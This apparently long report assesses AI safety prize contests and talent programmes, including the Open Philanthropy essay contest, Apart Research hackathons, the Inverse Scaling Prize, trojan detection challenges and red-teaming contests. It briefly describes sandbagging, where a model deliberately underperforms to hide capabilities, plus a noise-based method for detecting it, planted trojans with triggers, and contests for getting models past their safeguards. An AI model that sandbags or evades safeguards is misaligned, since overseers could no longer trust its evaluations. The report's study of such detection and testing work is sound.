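Three of the winning essays were public before the contest opened in March 2023, but the prize could probably still have caused two of them, because the contest was pre-announced on 21 November 2022. Two days after the pre-announcement, Halperin seconded a reader's request for confirmation that work published since 23 September would be eligible. He and his co-authors posted their essay on 10 January, so at least one of them had the contest in mind about seven weeks before posting. They may have had a draft by then, but the prize could still have helped them finish it.

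Wheaton also revised his work to enter the contest. He posted the first part of his argument, *Order Matters for Deceptive Alignment* (DavidW, 2023), on 15 February and the second part the following week. He later combined the two and made significant changes for his entry. The prize apparently shaped the final essay, but that doesn't mean it got him interested in the subject.

Bates's essay is the exception, since he posted it in October 2022, before Open Philanthropy had mentioned a contest. At the time, the Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was running a similar contest, with up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its views on AI. FTX collapsed in November, and Open Philanthropy set up its own contest partly so that the work on those entries wouldn't be wasted. Bates may well have written his essay for the Future Fund's prize rather than the Open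 Philanthropy prize he won.

None of the winners seems to have said publicly whether they would have written their essays without the contest. The clearest statement comes from an entrant in the Future Fund's competition who had a part-time grant for AI safety. Commenting on Schukraft's pre-announcement, the entrant said the time spent on the essay was "strictly additive" because it replaced a week of unrelated business rather than funded research. They thought it extremely unlikely that they would have written the essay without some financial incentive. They also noticed that a later prize gave them a reason to withhold information so that their entry would look more original, but they published the information anyway.

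Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, doubted that such contests led to much good work, especially work that people would not have done anyway. Dan Oblinger was more hopeful. He suspected that for every researcher with full-time funding there were ten qualified people with new ideas who would never get it, and that prizes were a cheap way to involve them. He added that part-time work takes longer and benefits from feedback, so a contest for unpublished work would suit such people badly. Open Philanthropy partly avoided this problem by accepting essays that people had already posted and discussed.

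Manifund, a charitable funding platform, let entrants raise money before the judging by selling investors a share of any winnings. This could have helped someone who couldn't afford weeks of unpaid writing, but there is no sign that it affected who won.

### What the authors did next

Halperin has moved a long way towards AI while remaining an economist. When he won, his dissertation was on monetary economics and his main job-market paper was about how central banks should respond to price changes. He listed the prize first among his honours. After a year at Stanford he became an assistant professor, and University of Virginia's *Basil Halperin* describes him as studying both monetary policy and the economics of AI. The prize-winning essay became an academic paper. RePEc's *Basil Halperin* also lists a paper on forecasting AI's economic effects, written with Ezra Karger of the Forecasting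 Research Institute and others.

In *Basil Halperin*, a podcast interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Halperin described how he became interested in AI. He read Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* at school and assumed he had decades before any of it mattered. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, he "freaked out a little bit for a week or two" and was gradually drawn into working on AI. He didn't mention the prize. It may have helped him get a job, or made it easier to present AI as a serious topic for an economist, but his interest in AI predated the contest.

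Halperin now helps run a fellowship at the payments company Stripe for early-career economists who study AI. He has been stricter than most contest organisers about claiming credit for results. When the interviewers asked which papers the fellowship had generated, he said there were "no counterfactual papers yet", although the fellows had produced plenty of good work.

Mazlish followed a similar path. Macro Musings, an economics podcast, introduced him as an economist at the University of Oxford and interviewed him partly about AI. In 2025 he and Philip Trammell organised a course on the economics of transformative AI, hosted by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Chow defended the essay in the forum's comments. Less is known about his later career.

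Freitas-Groff made the clearest move into the field. He later joined Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and worked on AI grants, including grants for research on whether AI systems could be sentient. Given his earlier involvement in effective altruism, he could easily have found such a job without the prize. Cohen took a research post at CHAI in Berkeley, and Pope kept arguing that AI would be easier to control than many people feared. Both were continuing work they had begun before the contest. It is unclear whether winning changed anything for Wheaton or Bates.

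### Paying critics

The best argument for the contest is that it paid people to tell a funder it was wrong. Jobs and grants in AI safety usually go to people who think the danger is serious, so someone who thinks it is exaggerated is less likely to be paid to say so. Schukraft noted that the winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy was, as one would expect when a funder asks for the best challenges to its views. The prizes also drew attention to overlooked work. One reader of the results said they had previously been aware of only Wheaton's essay. Mowshowitz wrote *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* because Pope's essay had won first prize.

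The less flattering view is that Open Philanthropy paid people who were already taking part in the debate about AI. The rules excluded its staff and their families but didn't mention people it already funded. The separate award to the Forecasting Research Institute fits this view. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $75,000 for its report on a 2022 tournament in which forecasters and experts debated the risks to humanity, and called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It hadn't paid for the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research. The award added about 1% to that, so it is unlikely to have brought in a critic who had no funding, though the institute used its thank-you message to advertise for research and data analysts.

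Both views are partly right, because they are about different kinds of outsider. The economists brought something that technical researchers lacked, and knew where to send it. But the contest had a modest effect on its sponsor. Schukraft commented under Open Philanthropy's results that he wouldn't interpret the winning entries as having moved the judges' views "a ton". Mowshowitz complained that readers couldn't tell which arguments the judges had found useful, and expected most of the effort to go to waste. Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay on when AGI would arrive, noted that five of the six winners had addressed the other question, and wished the judges had stated their preference beforehand.

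Wheaton and Bates are the most likely examples of critics the field would not otherwise have paid, since neither is known to have had a job or grant for work on AI. Together they received $62,500, a little over a quarter of the prize money.

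## Apart Research hackathons: frequent small contests that lead into a fellowship

In January 2026, people in 26 countries submitted 70 projects to a weekend contest on how AI systems manipulate people. The event page, Apart Research's *AI Manipulation Hackathon*, offered $2,000 in prizes, or about $29 per entry. The ELK contest had paid about $1,390 per entry and the Open Philanthropy contest nearly $1,700. Apart Research, a non-profit, has averaged more than one hackathon a month since November 2022. The prizes are too small to be the main attraction. Apart says it uses the weekends to recruit people for a mentored fellowship that lasts several months.

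### From a weekend to a fellowship

Each event has a topic, such as deception or biosecurity. Apart Research's *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society* gives a timetable in which participants hear a talk on Friday evening, European time, and split into teams. They start work at 8:30 p.m. and have until 4 a.m. on Monday to submit. Judges then read the projects, and the teams give short talks at an award ceremony on Wednesday. People can take part online or at a local site, where volunteers arrange a room, food and mentors. The Global South AI Safety Hackathon in June 2026 had 17 local sites in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Each team at that event had to write a report of four to eight pages.

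*The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes the judging plans for an April 2026 event. More than 40 judges from biosecurity and AI safety organisations would score entries on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity, and award $6,000 in prizes.

Apart then invites the best teams to continue. They have about two weeks to turn their entry into a polished blog post as their application to the next stage, the Studio. Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* describes the Studio as about four weeks of mostly self-directed work on a research proposal, with feedback sessions on request and a short progress form every week. Teams with suitable proposals may then join the fellowship, where they work part-time and remotely for four to six months towards a peer-reviewed paper. Apart gives them mentors, computing power and a weekly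 meeting.

By this point Apart is choosing people as much as projects. It wants fellows who are reliable, work well in a remote team and have enough time. It may invite someone like that to join another team even if their own proposal fails. A judge couldn't learn much about these qualities from a report written in a weekend. Some events also lead to openings at other organizations. Apart Research's *The Technical AI Governance Challenge*, for another January 2026 event, promised top entrants interviews for a job at Lucid Computing and for a fellowship at MIRI.

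### How many people get through

Apart has published running totals in its appeals to donors. The table leaves a gap where an appeal gave no figure.

| Date | Events | Participants | Entries | Fellows | Peer-reviewed papers | Later jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 19 | 1,248 | 209 | 24 | | |
| Late 2024 | 20+ | 2,100+ | 350+ | | 13 | |
| Mid-2025 | 42 | 3,500+ | | 105 | 22 | 26 |
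| November 2025 | 45 | 5,000+ | 485 | 105 | 22 | 30 |
| Early 2026 | 55 | 6,000+ | | | 22 | |

The November 2025 figures in *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025) work out to roughly one entry for every ten participants and one published paper for every 22 entries. If teams averaged three people, the 485 entries had about 1,450 authors, or 29% of participants. The 105 fellows equal about 7% of those authors and 2% of participants. The 30 people who later found jobs equal about 0.6% of participants. They would be 29% of the fellows if all 30 had been fellows, but some may have gone straight from a hackathon to a job.

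These percentages could be too high or too low. The totals appear to add up attendance at each event, so a person who came to four hackathons would count four times, and the share of individuals who became fellows would be higher than 2%. The November total probably also includes more than 1,000 people at an event that was still running when the appeal appeared, so Apart could hardly have counted their reports yet.

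Apart's participant counts also overstate how many people finished a project. Its hackathon on deception in June 2024 had 189 participants and 21 entries, or nine people per entry. Apart's teams weren't that big, so many participants must have signed up and then submitted nothing. By comparison, the European Commission's *EUDIS Hackathon Autumn 2025 Edition EU-Wide Pitching Competition Winners* (2026) counted 471 participants and 129 entries at a weekend hackathon on space and defence in October 2025. That is fewer than four people per entry, so nearly everyone must have been on a team that finished.

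Local organisers have given better counts. Gelves (2026) reports in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* that 179 people applied to the Colombian site. He accepted about 60, 33 turned up on the Friday, and 25 of those submitted 11 reports between them. So about three-quarters of those who attended helped submit a report, but nearly half of those he accepted never came. *Running two AI safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (AI Safety México, Montalvo and colleagues, 2026) reports 106 people registered, 65 attending and 19 projects for the same event. Apart took one of those projects into its fellowship.

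Apart has followed one event further than the others, a March 2024 hackathon it ran with METR, which needed tasks for its tests of AI models. According to Apart, the 168 participants produced 230 ideas for tests, 108 detailed specifications and 28 working versions. Ten participants (6%) joined the fellowship. Six months later they were finishing five projects, and workshops at a major AI conference had accepted two of them. Six of the ten were moving into AI safety from careers in technology and cybersecurity, and the other four were still students.

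Apart reported the same number of fellows in November 2025 as in mid-2025, although it had added about 1,500 participants. Some of the figures may be out of date, since the November appeal mentions newly accepted papers without changing the total number of papers. But Apart had also shrunk from eight full-time staff to about four after a funding crisis, and JaimeRV wrote that it couldn't support all the qualified people who applied. Letting another hundred people join an online weekend takes Apart little extra work, but every fellow needs months of somebody's attention. The shortage of mentors that readers of the Alignment Prize complained about in 2019 limits Apart too.

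### Who comes

Apart says it is mainly looking for experienced technical people who can't drop everything for a full-time programme. Its co-founder Esben Kran objected to the idea that Apart was a pipeline for undergraduates in a reply to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a 2025 question on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that most participants were graduate students or older and that about 30% to 40% were mid-career technical professionals, but said he could double-check the numbers.

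The Mexican sites drew a younger crowd, mostly students and people early in their careers from two partner universities. The organisers say that none had published or done research on AI safety, and that only a handful had come across it even informally. If that is right, essentially all 65 were newcomers, a higher share than has been shown for any other contest described so far.

Gelves has survey answers from 13 of the 33 people who attended the Bogotá site. Two had published work on AI safety. Nine had at most taken a course or read about it, and two of those nine knew nothing about the subject. But Gelves had given priority to applicants who had already engaged with AI safety, and he asked each of them which problem they would work on and how they would start.

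The selected group did much better. Six of its 11 projects finished in the top fifth of all 216 entries to the Global South event, compared with one of the 19 Mexican projects. Chance would put about two of the selected group's projects and four of the Mexican ones there. This comparison suggests that earlier experience mattered a good deal, although AI Safety México concluded that it mattered less than the organisers had expected. Experience may not explain the whole difference, because Bogotá also accepted only a third of its applicants, and Gelves knew of no other site where expert mentors were available all weekend.

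Apart doesn't report in its appeals how many people return for a second or third hackathon. That number would be useful, since a series of small contests makes returning possible. Some people do return, including Nora Petrova, a researcher at the survey company Prolific. She said that a few Apart hackathons had led her to apply to LASR Labs, a research programme in London, and she later became an Apart fellow.

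Surveys show that participants enjoy the hackathons. In an appeal in early 2024, Apart Research reported that the average participant had moved 9.15 percentage points towards working on AI safety. In another appeal later that year, it reported an average score of 8.9 out of 10 for how likely participants were to recommend the hackathons, but only 5.7 out of 10 for the effect on their decision to pursue a career in the field. The second score is probably the better guide to whether the hackathons bring people into the field, because people can enjoy a weekend without changing their plans. Neither appeal gave the number of respondents, and people who enjoyed the event or stayed to the end may have been more likely to respond.

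For Bogotá, at least, we know how many people attended. After the event, 14 of the 16 people who answered Apart's survey there said they were trying to move into AI safety, though Gelves advised readers to treat this with caution. Even if nobody else was trying, that would be 42% of the people who came, which is impressive for one weekend. But they answered soon after an exciting event, and some of them must have been trying before it.

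### Three people Apart presents as successes

Cameron Tice was a recent biology graduate when he led the winning team at the June 2024 hackathon on deception. His team was looking for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. They gradually added random noise to the model's parameters. An ordinary model gets worse as the noise increases, but the sandbagging models first got better, presumably because the noise disrupted the pretence before it destroyed the skill. Kran and Vaidheeswaran (2024), in *Finding Deception in Language Models*, report that the method needs few resources and worked on two openly available models. JaimeRV reports that Anthropic and the UK government's AI safety institute have used it.

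Tice said that August that the weekend had been his first chance to lead a research project in the field, and that it had "(hopefully) served as a launch pad for my career shift". He went on to found Geodesic Research, an AI safety group. According to *Hacking away at p(doom)*, an account of another small hackathon, Geodesic was keen to help run the next one. Tice's account is unusually good evidence for the hackathon because he gave it before anyone knew how his career would turn out. But he was already planning a career shift when he entered, and one of his teammates, Fedor Ryzhenkov, was working as a safety researcher at Palisade Research.

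Philip Quirke worked in information technology and had no experience of AI. In an unsigned testimonial that is evidently his, published in Apart's early-2024 appeal, he called his first hackathon "a tough weekend" in which he made little progress, though he got positive feedback. Many contests would have ended there for him, but he joined Apart's fellowship, became a project manager at FAR AI, a safety research organisation, and later led research at Martian, an AI company. He has produced five papers and won $90,000 in grants. He wrote that if he landed a job in AI safety, it would be because of the fellowship. He too was already trying to change career, but his account is the best evidence that Apart's sequence can help someone whose first entry wasn't very good.

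Sami Jawhar joined METR's technical staff largely because of a hackathon project, according to Apart. He is evidently the unnamed entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics whom Apart described as a participant in the March 2024 event, where entrants built the kind of test that METR's own staff build. Like the ELK contest, the event served as a work sample, but METR could also watch people work for a weekend, and it got 28 usable tests whether or not it hired anyone.

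Apart chose these stories because they turned out well. JaimeRV's appeal calls them "success stories" and links to a longer list of the "best case studies". Kran explained in 2025 that anecdotes had mattered more to funders than Apart expected, and that it had given them too little space in its applications. Apart then gathered more of them for a campaign warning that it might have to close, which gave former fellows a reason to be generous. The stories aren't false because of this, but with 30 jobs among several thousand participants, the hackathons could have transformed a few lives and changed nothing for most people.

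The number of jobs is also an imprecise measure. Kran's list of employers includes METR and Google DeepMind, but also organisations concerned with animals or commercial security, so Apart counts more than paid AI safety work as a placement. But JaimeRV admits that Apart kept little data on people at its local sites, and organisers in Paris and at Georgia Tech have reported career changes that Apart may have missed.

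### Whether small stakes suit beginners

Apart's sequence comes close to the gradual rewards that Slepnev recommended for beginners. A beginner commits only a weekend, works with other people and can ask a mentor for help. If it goes badly, they can enter another event within weeks, whereas people who missed the Alignment Prize's last deadline had no later round to enter.

Attendance has also grown, from an average of 66 participants at Apart's first 19 events to over 500 at the one in January 2026, while entries to the Alignment Prize fell from over 40 to 10. These totals show no sign that lists of polished winners scare beginners away. But Apart kept adding partners, local sites and advertising, so new participants could have replaced those who gave up. The share of participants who return would settle this, because discouraged people don't come back.

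Not everyone can spare a weekend. The last day of the Bogotá event was also a national election day, and one of the strongest applicants had to work at the polls. Twelve people stayed until five in the morning to finish. The site had unreliable internet and no free computing credits, so some participants paid for their own. A weekend is far less time than the month one LessWrong employee thought a winning Alignment Prize entry would take, but it still favours people without small children.

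For most entries, a weekend must be too short for serious research. Organisers in Mexico found that many participants arrived expecting to build a product, and mentors had to explain what a research question was. The 22 papers came out of months of further work on a small minority of projects, and Kran wrote that most of Apart's labour goes into the later programmes. The weekends alone would therefore be an inefficient way to produce research, though METR's tests show that they can be useful to a sponsor that needs many small, well-defined pieces of work.

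The objection is weaker against the hackathons as a way of finding people. Tice's idea was simple enough to try in 40 hours, and the quality of Quirke's first project hardly mattered. A short task can show whether two strangers enjoy working together and whether one of them finishes things. The fellowship then lets Apart better judge whether either would stick with a problem for a year, which a short task can't show.

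The harder objection is that attending a hackathon doesn't show that it brought someone into the field. A newcomer who entered one in July 2026 explains in *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* that the mission of AI safety had recently begun to appeal to them and that they wanted to apply their skills to it. Their interest came before the hackathon, and someone like that might have found a course or a fellowship a month later anyway. Luke Marks, a former fellow who went on to a research fellowship at Anthropic, credits Apart with saving him one and a half to two years. He can only guess how long it would have taken without Apart, but his claim is more believable than saying he would never have entered the field.

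No funder has publicly settled the question. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* reproduces the record of a $161,280 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2025 for monthly hackathons. Open Philanthropy had supported Apart before, so it presumably saw some value in the hackathons, but Kran had hoped for more funding. Kran, whose organization was the applicant, also said that the Long-Term Future Fund had rated Apart's application very highly and turned it down only for lack of money.

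*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) is the best outside review. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked what 17 programmes, including Apart, had published about their results. None had compared its participants with similar people who were turned away, and only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims. She suggests comparing people who were narrowly accepted with those who narrowly missed out, and notes that their outcomes are often visible on LinkedIn.

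Apart is better placed to do this than the organisers of the one-off contests, because it has had hundreds of entries and, according to Gelves's account, ranked all 216 from the Global South event. At every event, it could take the teams just above and below the cutoff for an invitation to the Studio, and count how many members of each group work in AI safety two years later. Scores from different panels of judges wouldn't be strictly comparable, and this method would measure only the effect of the later programmes. To measure the effect of the weekend itself, Apart would need to compare participants with people who wanted to come but couldn't. The Bogotá site turned away about 120 such people in June, but Gelves selected participants partly on their earlier interest in the field, so the two groups already differed.

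### What an entry shows when AI can write it

When Apart began, running a working experiment in a weekend showed that at least one team member could program, read a technical paper and keep working until Sunday night. AI models can now do much of the programming and most of the writing. Gelves, a political scientist, used an AI coding agent to rebuild his organisation's website while preparing the Bogotá event. In *RITSEC 2026* (2026), an organiser recalls a widespread view that players in security contests, who race to break into test systems, could no longer place well without giving some of the work to a model.

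The invented figures used earlier for the ELK contest show how this affects an employer. In that example, 3 of the 10 good entrants and 2 of the other 90 produced a decent proposal, so 60% of those who succeeded were good. Suppose that with AI help, 9 of the 10 and 30 of the other 90 succeed. Then only 23% of those who succeed are good, while among those who fail the share is under 2%, because almost all the good entrants succeed. An employer could still use a failed entry to help rule someone out, but a decent proposal would be much weaker evidence that the entrant is good.

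Organisers have responded differently depending on what they want. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center ran another contest, on predicting how a randomly built neural network will behave without simply running it many times. *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offers $10,000 and $20,000 for the best methods in the contest's two phases and encourages the use of AI. Contestants must say how much of the code or text a model produced and label any explanation they haven't checked. The center says it cares about the quality of the contribution, however the contestant produced it. That makes sense when the center is buying a method, but it would have been an odd rule for the ELK contest, where the center wanted to know whether to hire the author.

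Contest organizers who want to judge people need some evidence that entrants understand their own work. The program committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has the same problem with papers. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write about important problems without understanding them. The committee lets authors use AI, but limits each to five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work.

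Apart could copy this without adding much work for judges. If each of the 216 Global South entries had come with a five-minute video, watching them all once would have taken 18 hours, or under half an hour each for a panel of 40 judges. However, an author can read out a script that a model wrote, and one confident speaker can cover for two teammates who did very little. Answers to a few live questions would be harder to fake. A good answer would explain where the solution breaks and which assumptions it makes, which Daniel Hernández, a mentor at the Guadalajara site, said participants could do by the final presentations.

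Apart's later stages already supply some of this evidence, because it is hard to get through months of weekly meetings without understanding the project. The first cut is weaker because judges have only the report, and they score it partly on clarity, which anyone can now get from a model. Originality may remain a better signal when it depends on knowledge that most people lack. One of the winning Bogotá teams compiled a dataset of attacks by Colombian armed groups using modified commercial drones, and a Mexican team tested whether regional slang could get past a model's safeguards. Judges can learn something about a team from its choice of a good question, even if a model wrote the code.

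AI help also allows people to enter who otherwise would not have. Someone with a good question about Colombian drones and no programming skills can now run an experiment in a weekend, and Apart has always said it wants people from other fields. It will probably get more of these entrants, but also more competent-looking reports from people who understood very little. In late 2025 it had about four full-time staff to distinguish between the two.

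## Contests for machine-learning engineers and security testers

Contests that score entries by whether a program gives the right answers avoid part of the problem that Apart's judges face, which is that a polished report can hide its author's poor understanding of the project. They might also attract engineers who have never read an alignment forum, because a leaderboard, a public ranking of scores, shows them what counts as a good entry and they can reach the top without having to impress a judge. However, the people who do well may mainly be those who are good at contests, and they may leave as soon as someone else offers a prize.

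### Language researchers and the Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, paid for tasks on which larger models do worse, since such tasks might show that training was causing unwanted behavior. One winning task asked models to copy sentences that contained small mistakes. Small models usually copied the mistakes, while larger ones were more likely to correct them.

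The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize advertised to language researchers through the Association for Computational Linguistics, their main professional body. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* listed a grand prize of $100,000 and another $150,000 in smaller prizes. Entrants had to submit at least 300 examples of a task and a graph of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers supplied a notebook for drawing the graph and OpenAI gave participants credits for running its models, so entrants didn't need much money or computing power.

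The organisers then tried the entries on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case a task worked only on the models that entrants could test. To win, an entrant needed a measured result, but reviewers also judged how important and surprising each task was.

McKenzie and colleagues count 99 submissions, 50 in the first round and 49 in the second. The first-round announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, gives 43 for the first round. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* gives over 80 unique submissions for the whole contest. Entrants could improve a first-round submission and resubmit it, which probably explains most of the difference between 80 and 99. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000, one more than planned, but no second prizes or grand prize, because no task met the criteria for either. They paid $55,000, or 22% of what they had offered.

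The affiliations in the table come from the contest paper, so some may be more recent than the entries.

| Winners | Affiliation | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Cavanagh, Andrew Gritsevskiy and Derik Kauffman | Cavendish Labs | 1 and 2 |
| Aaron Kirtland, with the Cavendish Labs team | Brown University | 2 |
| Zhengping Zhou and Yuhui Zhang | Stanford University | 1 |
| Xudong Shen | National University of Singapore | 1 |
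| The Floating Droid | Anonymous | 1 |
| Sicong Huang and Daniel Wurgaft | University of Toronto and Vector Institute | 2 |
| Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu | University of Washington | 2 |
| Alexis Ross and Max Weiss | MIT and Harvard Medical School | 2 |
| Tomasz Korbak | University of Sussex and NYU | 2 |
| Gabriel Recchia | Modulo Research | 2 |
| Tom Tseng | FAR AI | 2 |

Eleven of the 17 winners were at universities. None of the 16 who gave their names won the Alignment Prize, the AI Alignment Awards or the Open Philanthropy contest. Several of the people running the prize, however, won other AI safety contests. Ethan Perez, one of the organisers, was later on a winning team in the AI Alignment Awards with Kamile Lukosiute and Sam Ringer, who both reviewed entries here. Other reviewers included Beth Barnes, an ELK winner, and Quintin Pope, who would soon win $50,000 from Open Philanthropy.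 Most winners therefore came from outside the circle that ran the contest, perhaps because the task was measurable or because the organisers advertised to a different profession.

Some winners had connections to the organisers. The paper lists Tseng at FAR AI, which handled the prize money and employed several organisers. Korbak was probably working with Perez and another organiser, Samuel Bowman, when he entered, because a paper he co-wrote with them appeared four months after the contest closed. Measured results are a protection in cases like these, because anyone who suspected favouritism could download the winning tasks and run them on a model, a check that isn't possible for a judge's opinion of an essay.

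The Floating Droid is the best example of an entrant winning without a reputation. Their task tested whether a model could tell a good bet from a lucky one, and OpenAI later used it to show that GPT-4 had improved on earlier models. But an anonymous entrant called P also won $10,000 in the ELK contest, so people without a reputation can sometimes win with a good written idea too.

It is unclear whether the prize changed any winner's career. All 17 became co-authors of the contest paper, and Zhang and Zhou also published their own paper on negation, the subject of their task. A doctoral student in language processing could do all this without changing fields. The findings dated quickly. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that six of the 11 trends reversed in a large enough model.

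### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A trojan is a hidden behaviour planted in a neural network and set off by a particular trigger. In 2022 the Trojan Detection Challenge offered $50,000 for the best ways of finding and analysing trojans. It also offered rewards that are worth more to an academic than to a hobbyist. According to the contest's website, *Trojan Detection Challenge*, the first-place teams could co-author a paper about the results and give a talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

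*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) lists 19 authors, who include some of the contest's organisers and evidently some of its winners, so the list is a rough guide to who won. Two of the organisers, Mazeika and Hendrycks, had email addresses at the University of Illinois and Berkeley. The addresses at Indiana University, Nanjing University of Science and Technology and Exness, an online broker, probably belonged to winners. No known winner of the contests judged on ideas came from any of those three organisations.

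The 2023 contest used language models and added a track for red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, the organisers ran each track with both smaller and larger models so that more people could take part. But few of those who registered stayed to the end. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 participants for trojan detection with the smaller models and 121 with the larger ones, while one entrant, Suri, reports in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* finishing 9th out of 26 and 7th out of 16.

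There is no clear case of anyone winning in both years. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) is by three people who won a 2023 track, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, and none of them co-wrote the 2022 paper. Another 2023 winner could have, but the task had changed a good deal, so the skills that won the first contest may not have helped much in the second.

The organisers needed human judgement even here. Mazeika (2023), in *TDC 2023 Update*, told contestants that manual evaluation decided the final order of the top ten red-teaming entries. Scores are easy to compute for thousands of attempts, but someone still has to check that a high score reflects what it is supposed to measure.

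### Who enters red-teaming contests

Public red-teaming contests have drawn far more people than any contest on alignment theory. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download, and offered $500,000 to people who found new flaws in it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company wanted researchers, developers and hobbyists to enter, and that the model would run on most computers with 16 gigabytes of memory. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete on prediction problems. By its end, it had drawn over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) by MCML, a Munich research centre whose team reached the top 20.

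A panel chose the winners of this Kaggle contest, although Kaggle is known for leaderboards. *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) lists seven judges, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. One of them, Samuel Marks, had won the largest award in the ELK contest three years earlier as a mathematics student.

The ten winners received $50,000 each. One was a partnership between University College London and Holistic AI (2025), a company that sells AI governance services. The company said in a press release that the win strengthened its leadership in the business, which suggests that it had commercial reasons to do this sort of work even without a prize. Individuals did well too. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the blogger ndurner describes receiving an honourable mention for a project that built on earlier research.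 A later post, *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, recalls that winners and honourable mentions all presented their work at a closing symposium, where Marks gave one of the opening talks. Presenting to that audience might well help someone with no contacts in the field more than a place on a leaderboard would.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests throughout the year on a website called the Arena. Contestants try to make models from the leading companies break their own rules. According to Gray Swan, the first contest, in September and October 2024, had $40,000 in prizes and 631 participants. The company described the participants as hackers and bug bounty hunters (people who earn money by reporting security flaws to companies) from around the world. The next spring the UK AI Security Institute was the main sponsor of a contest with $171,800 in prizes,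 and its staff reviewed contestants' appeals by hand. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes.

These companies want beginners as well as experts. Gray Swan's *Latest News* presents the 2026 contest as a search for the next generation of red teamers, from all backgrounds. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the announcement of a $100,000 contest that August, promised that anyone who could type could play and that the hardest levels would challenge the world's best testers.

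The number of people who sign up is a poor guide to how many do serious work.

| Contest | Signed up | Took part or finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan detection, smaller models, 2023 | 188 | 26 ranked | 14% |
| Trojan detection, larger models, 2023 | 121 | 16 ranked | 13% |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss challenge, 2025 | 5,900+ | 600+ entries | about 10% |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box contest | 504 | 217 active | 43% |

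The last row, from Bozdemir and Bertollo's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, counts everyone who attempted a challenge, which is much easier than submitting a finished entry. The other shares also look too low because a team of several people can submit a single entry. But the pattern is similar to Apart's. Gray Swan's totals need the same caution. Its *Test Safety at Scale* advertises more than 23,000 people, while a contest whose results the company published in March 2026 drew 464 red teamers.

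### The same people at the top

Good players can win scored contests more than once. At the 2023 red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention, one Stanford computer science student entered five times and had two of the four winning scores, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, the three people from Cavendish Labs won in both rounds.

Persistence accounts for some of this. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a winning score, someone who tries five times has a 23% chance of getting one, with no more skill than someone who tries once. A leaderboard that counts successful attacks favours people with more free time even more strongly, because every extra success adds to the total.

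Some people compete professionally. NVIDIA has a team of Kaggle Grandmasters, people who have reached the website's highest rank, and two of them came first on the public leaderboard of the ARC Prize 2025. That contest tests abstract reasoning and is unrelated to safety or to the Alignment Research Center, but amateurs could face similar competitors in a safety contest with a clear score and a large enough prize. The two already had an employer and a speciality, so a safety organisation that paid them a prize would probably have got a good program without gaining a new researcher.

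The order of the top teams can also depend on small differences. In a 2024 contest at an academic security conference, the teams in first and third place both broke every defence except their own. According to the announcement, SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Thanks to everyone and congrats to the winners!* (2024), the third-placed team needed more interactions to do it. An employer who would interview one of those teams should also interview the other.

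The concentration of prize money depends mostly on the rules. OpenAI offered ten equal prizes, so no team could win more than a tenth of the total. In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 contest, described below, first place in the final phase was worth half the total. Equal prizes seem better for finding people, since the difference between the first and tenth entries is often small and a sponsor learns about ten teams instead of three.

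Moving on to another contest isn't always a loss, either, because people may keep working on the same question. One commenter on the second-round results of the Inverse Scaling Prize had tested some of the winning tasks at an Apart hackathon and was thinking of testing them again more thoroughly.

### Hired from a leaderboard

From the beginning, Gray Swan has treated its contests as a way to recruit. In the notice for the first one, *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (2024), the company promised winners priority consideration for jobs and internships. It now also sets weekly challenges and gives each player a public profile, which Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* advertises as a track record that "gets you hired" for well-paid security work.

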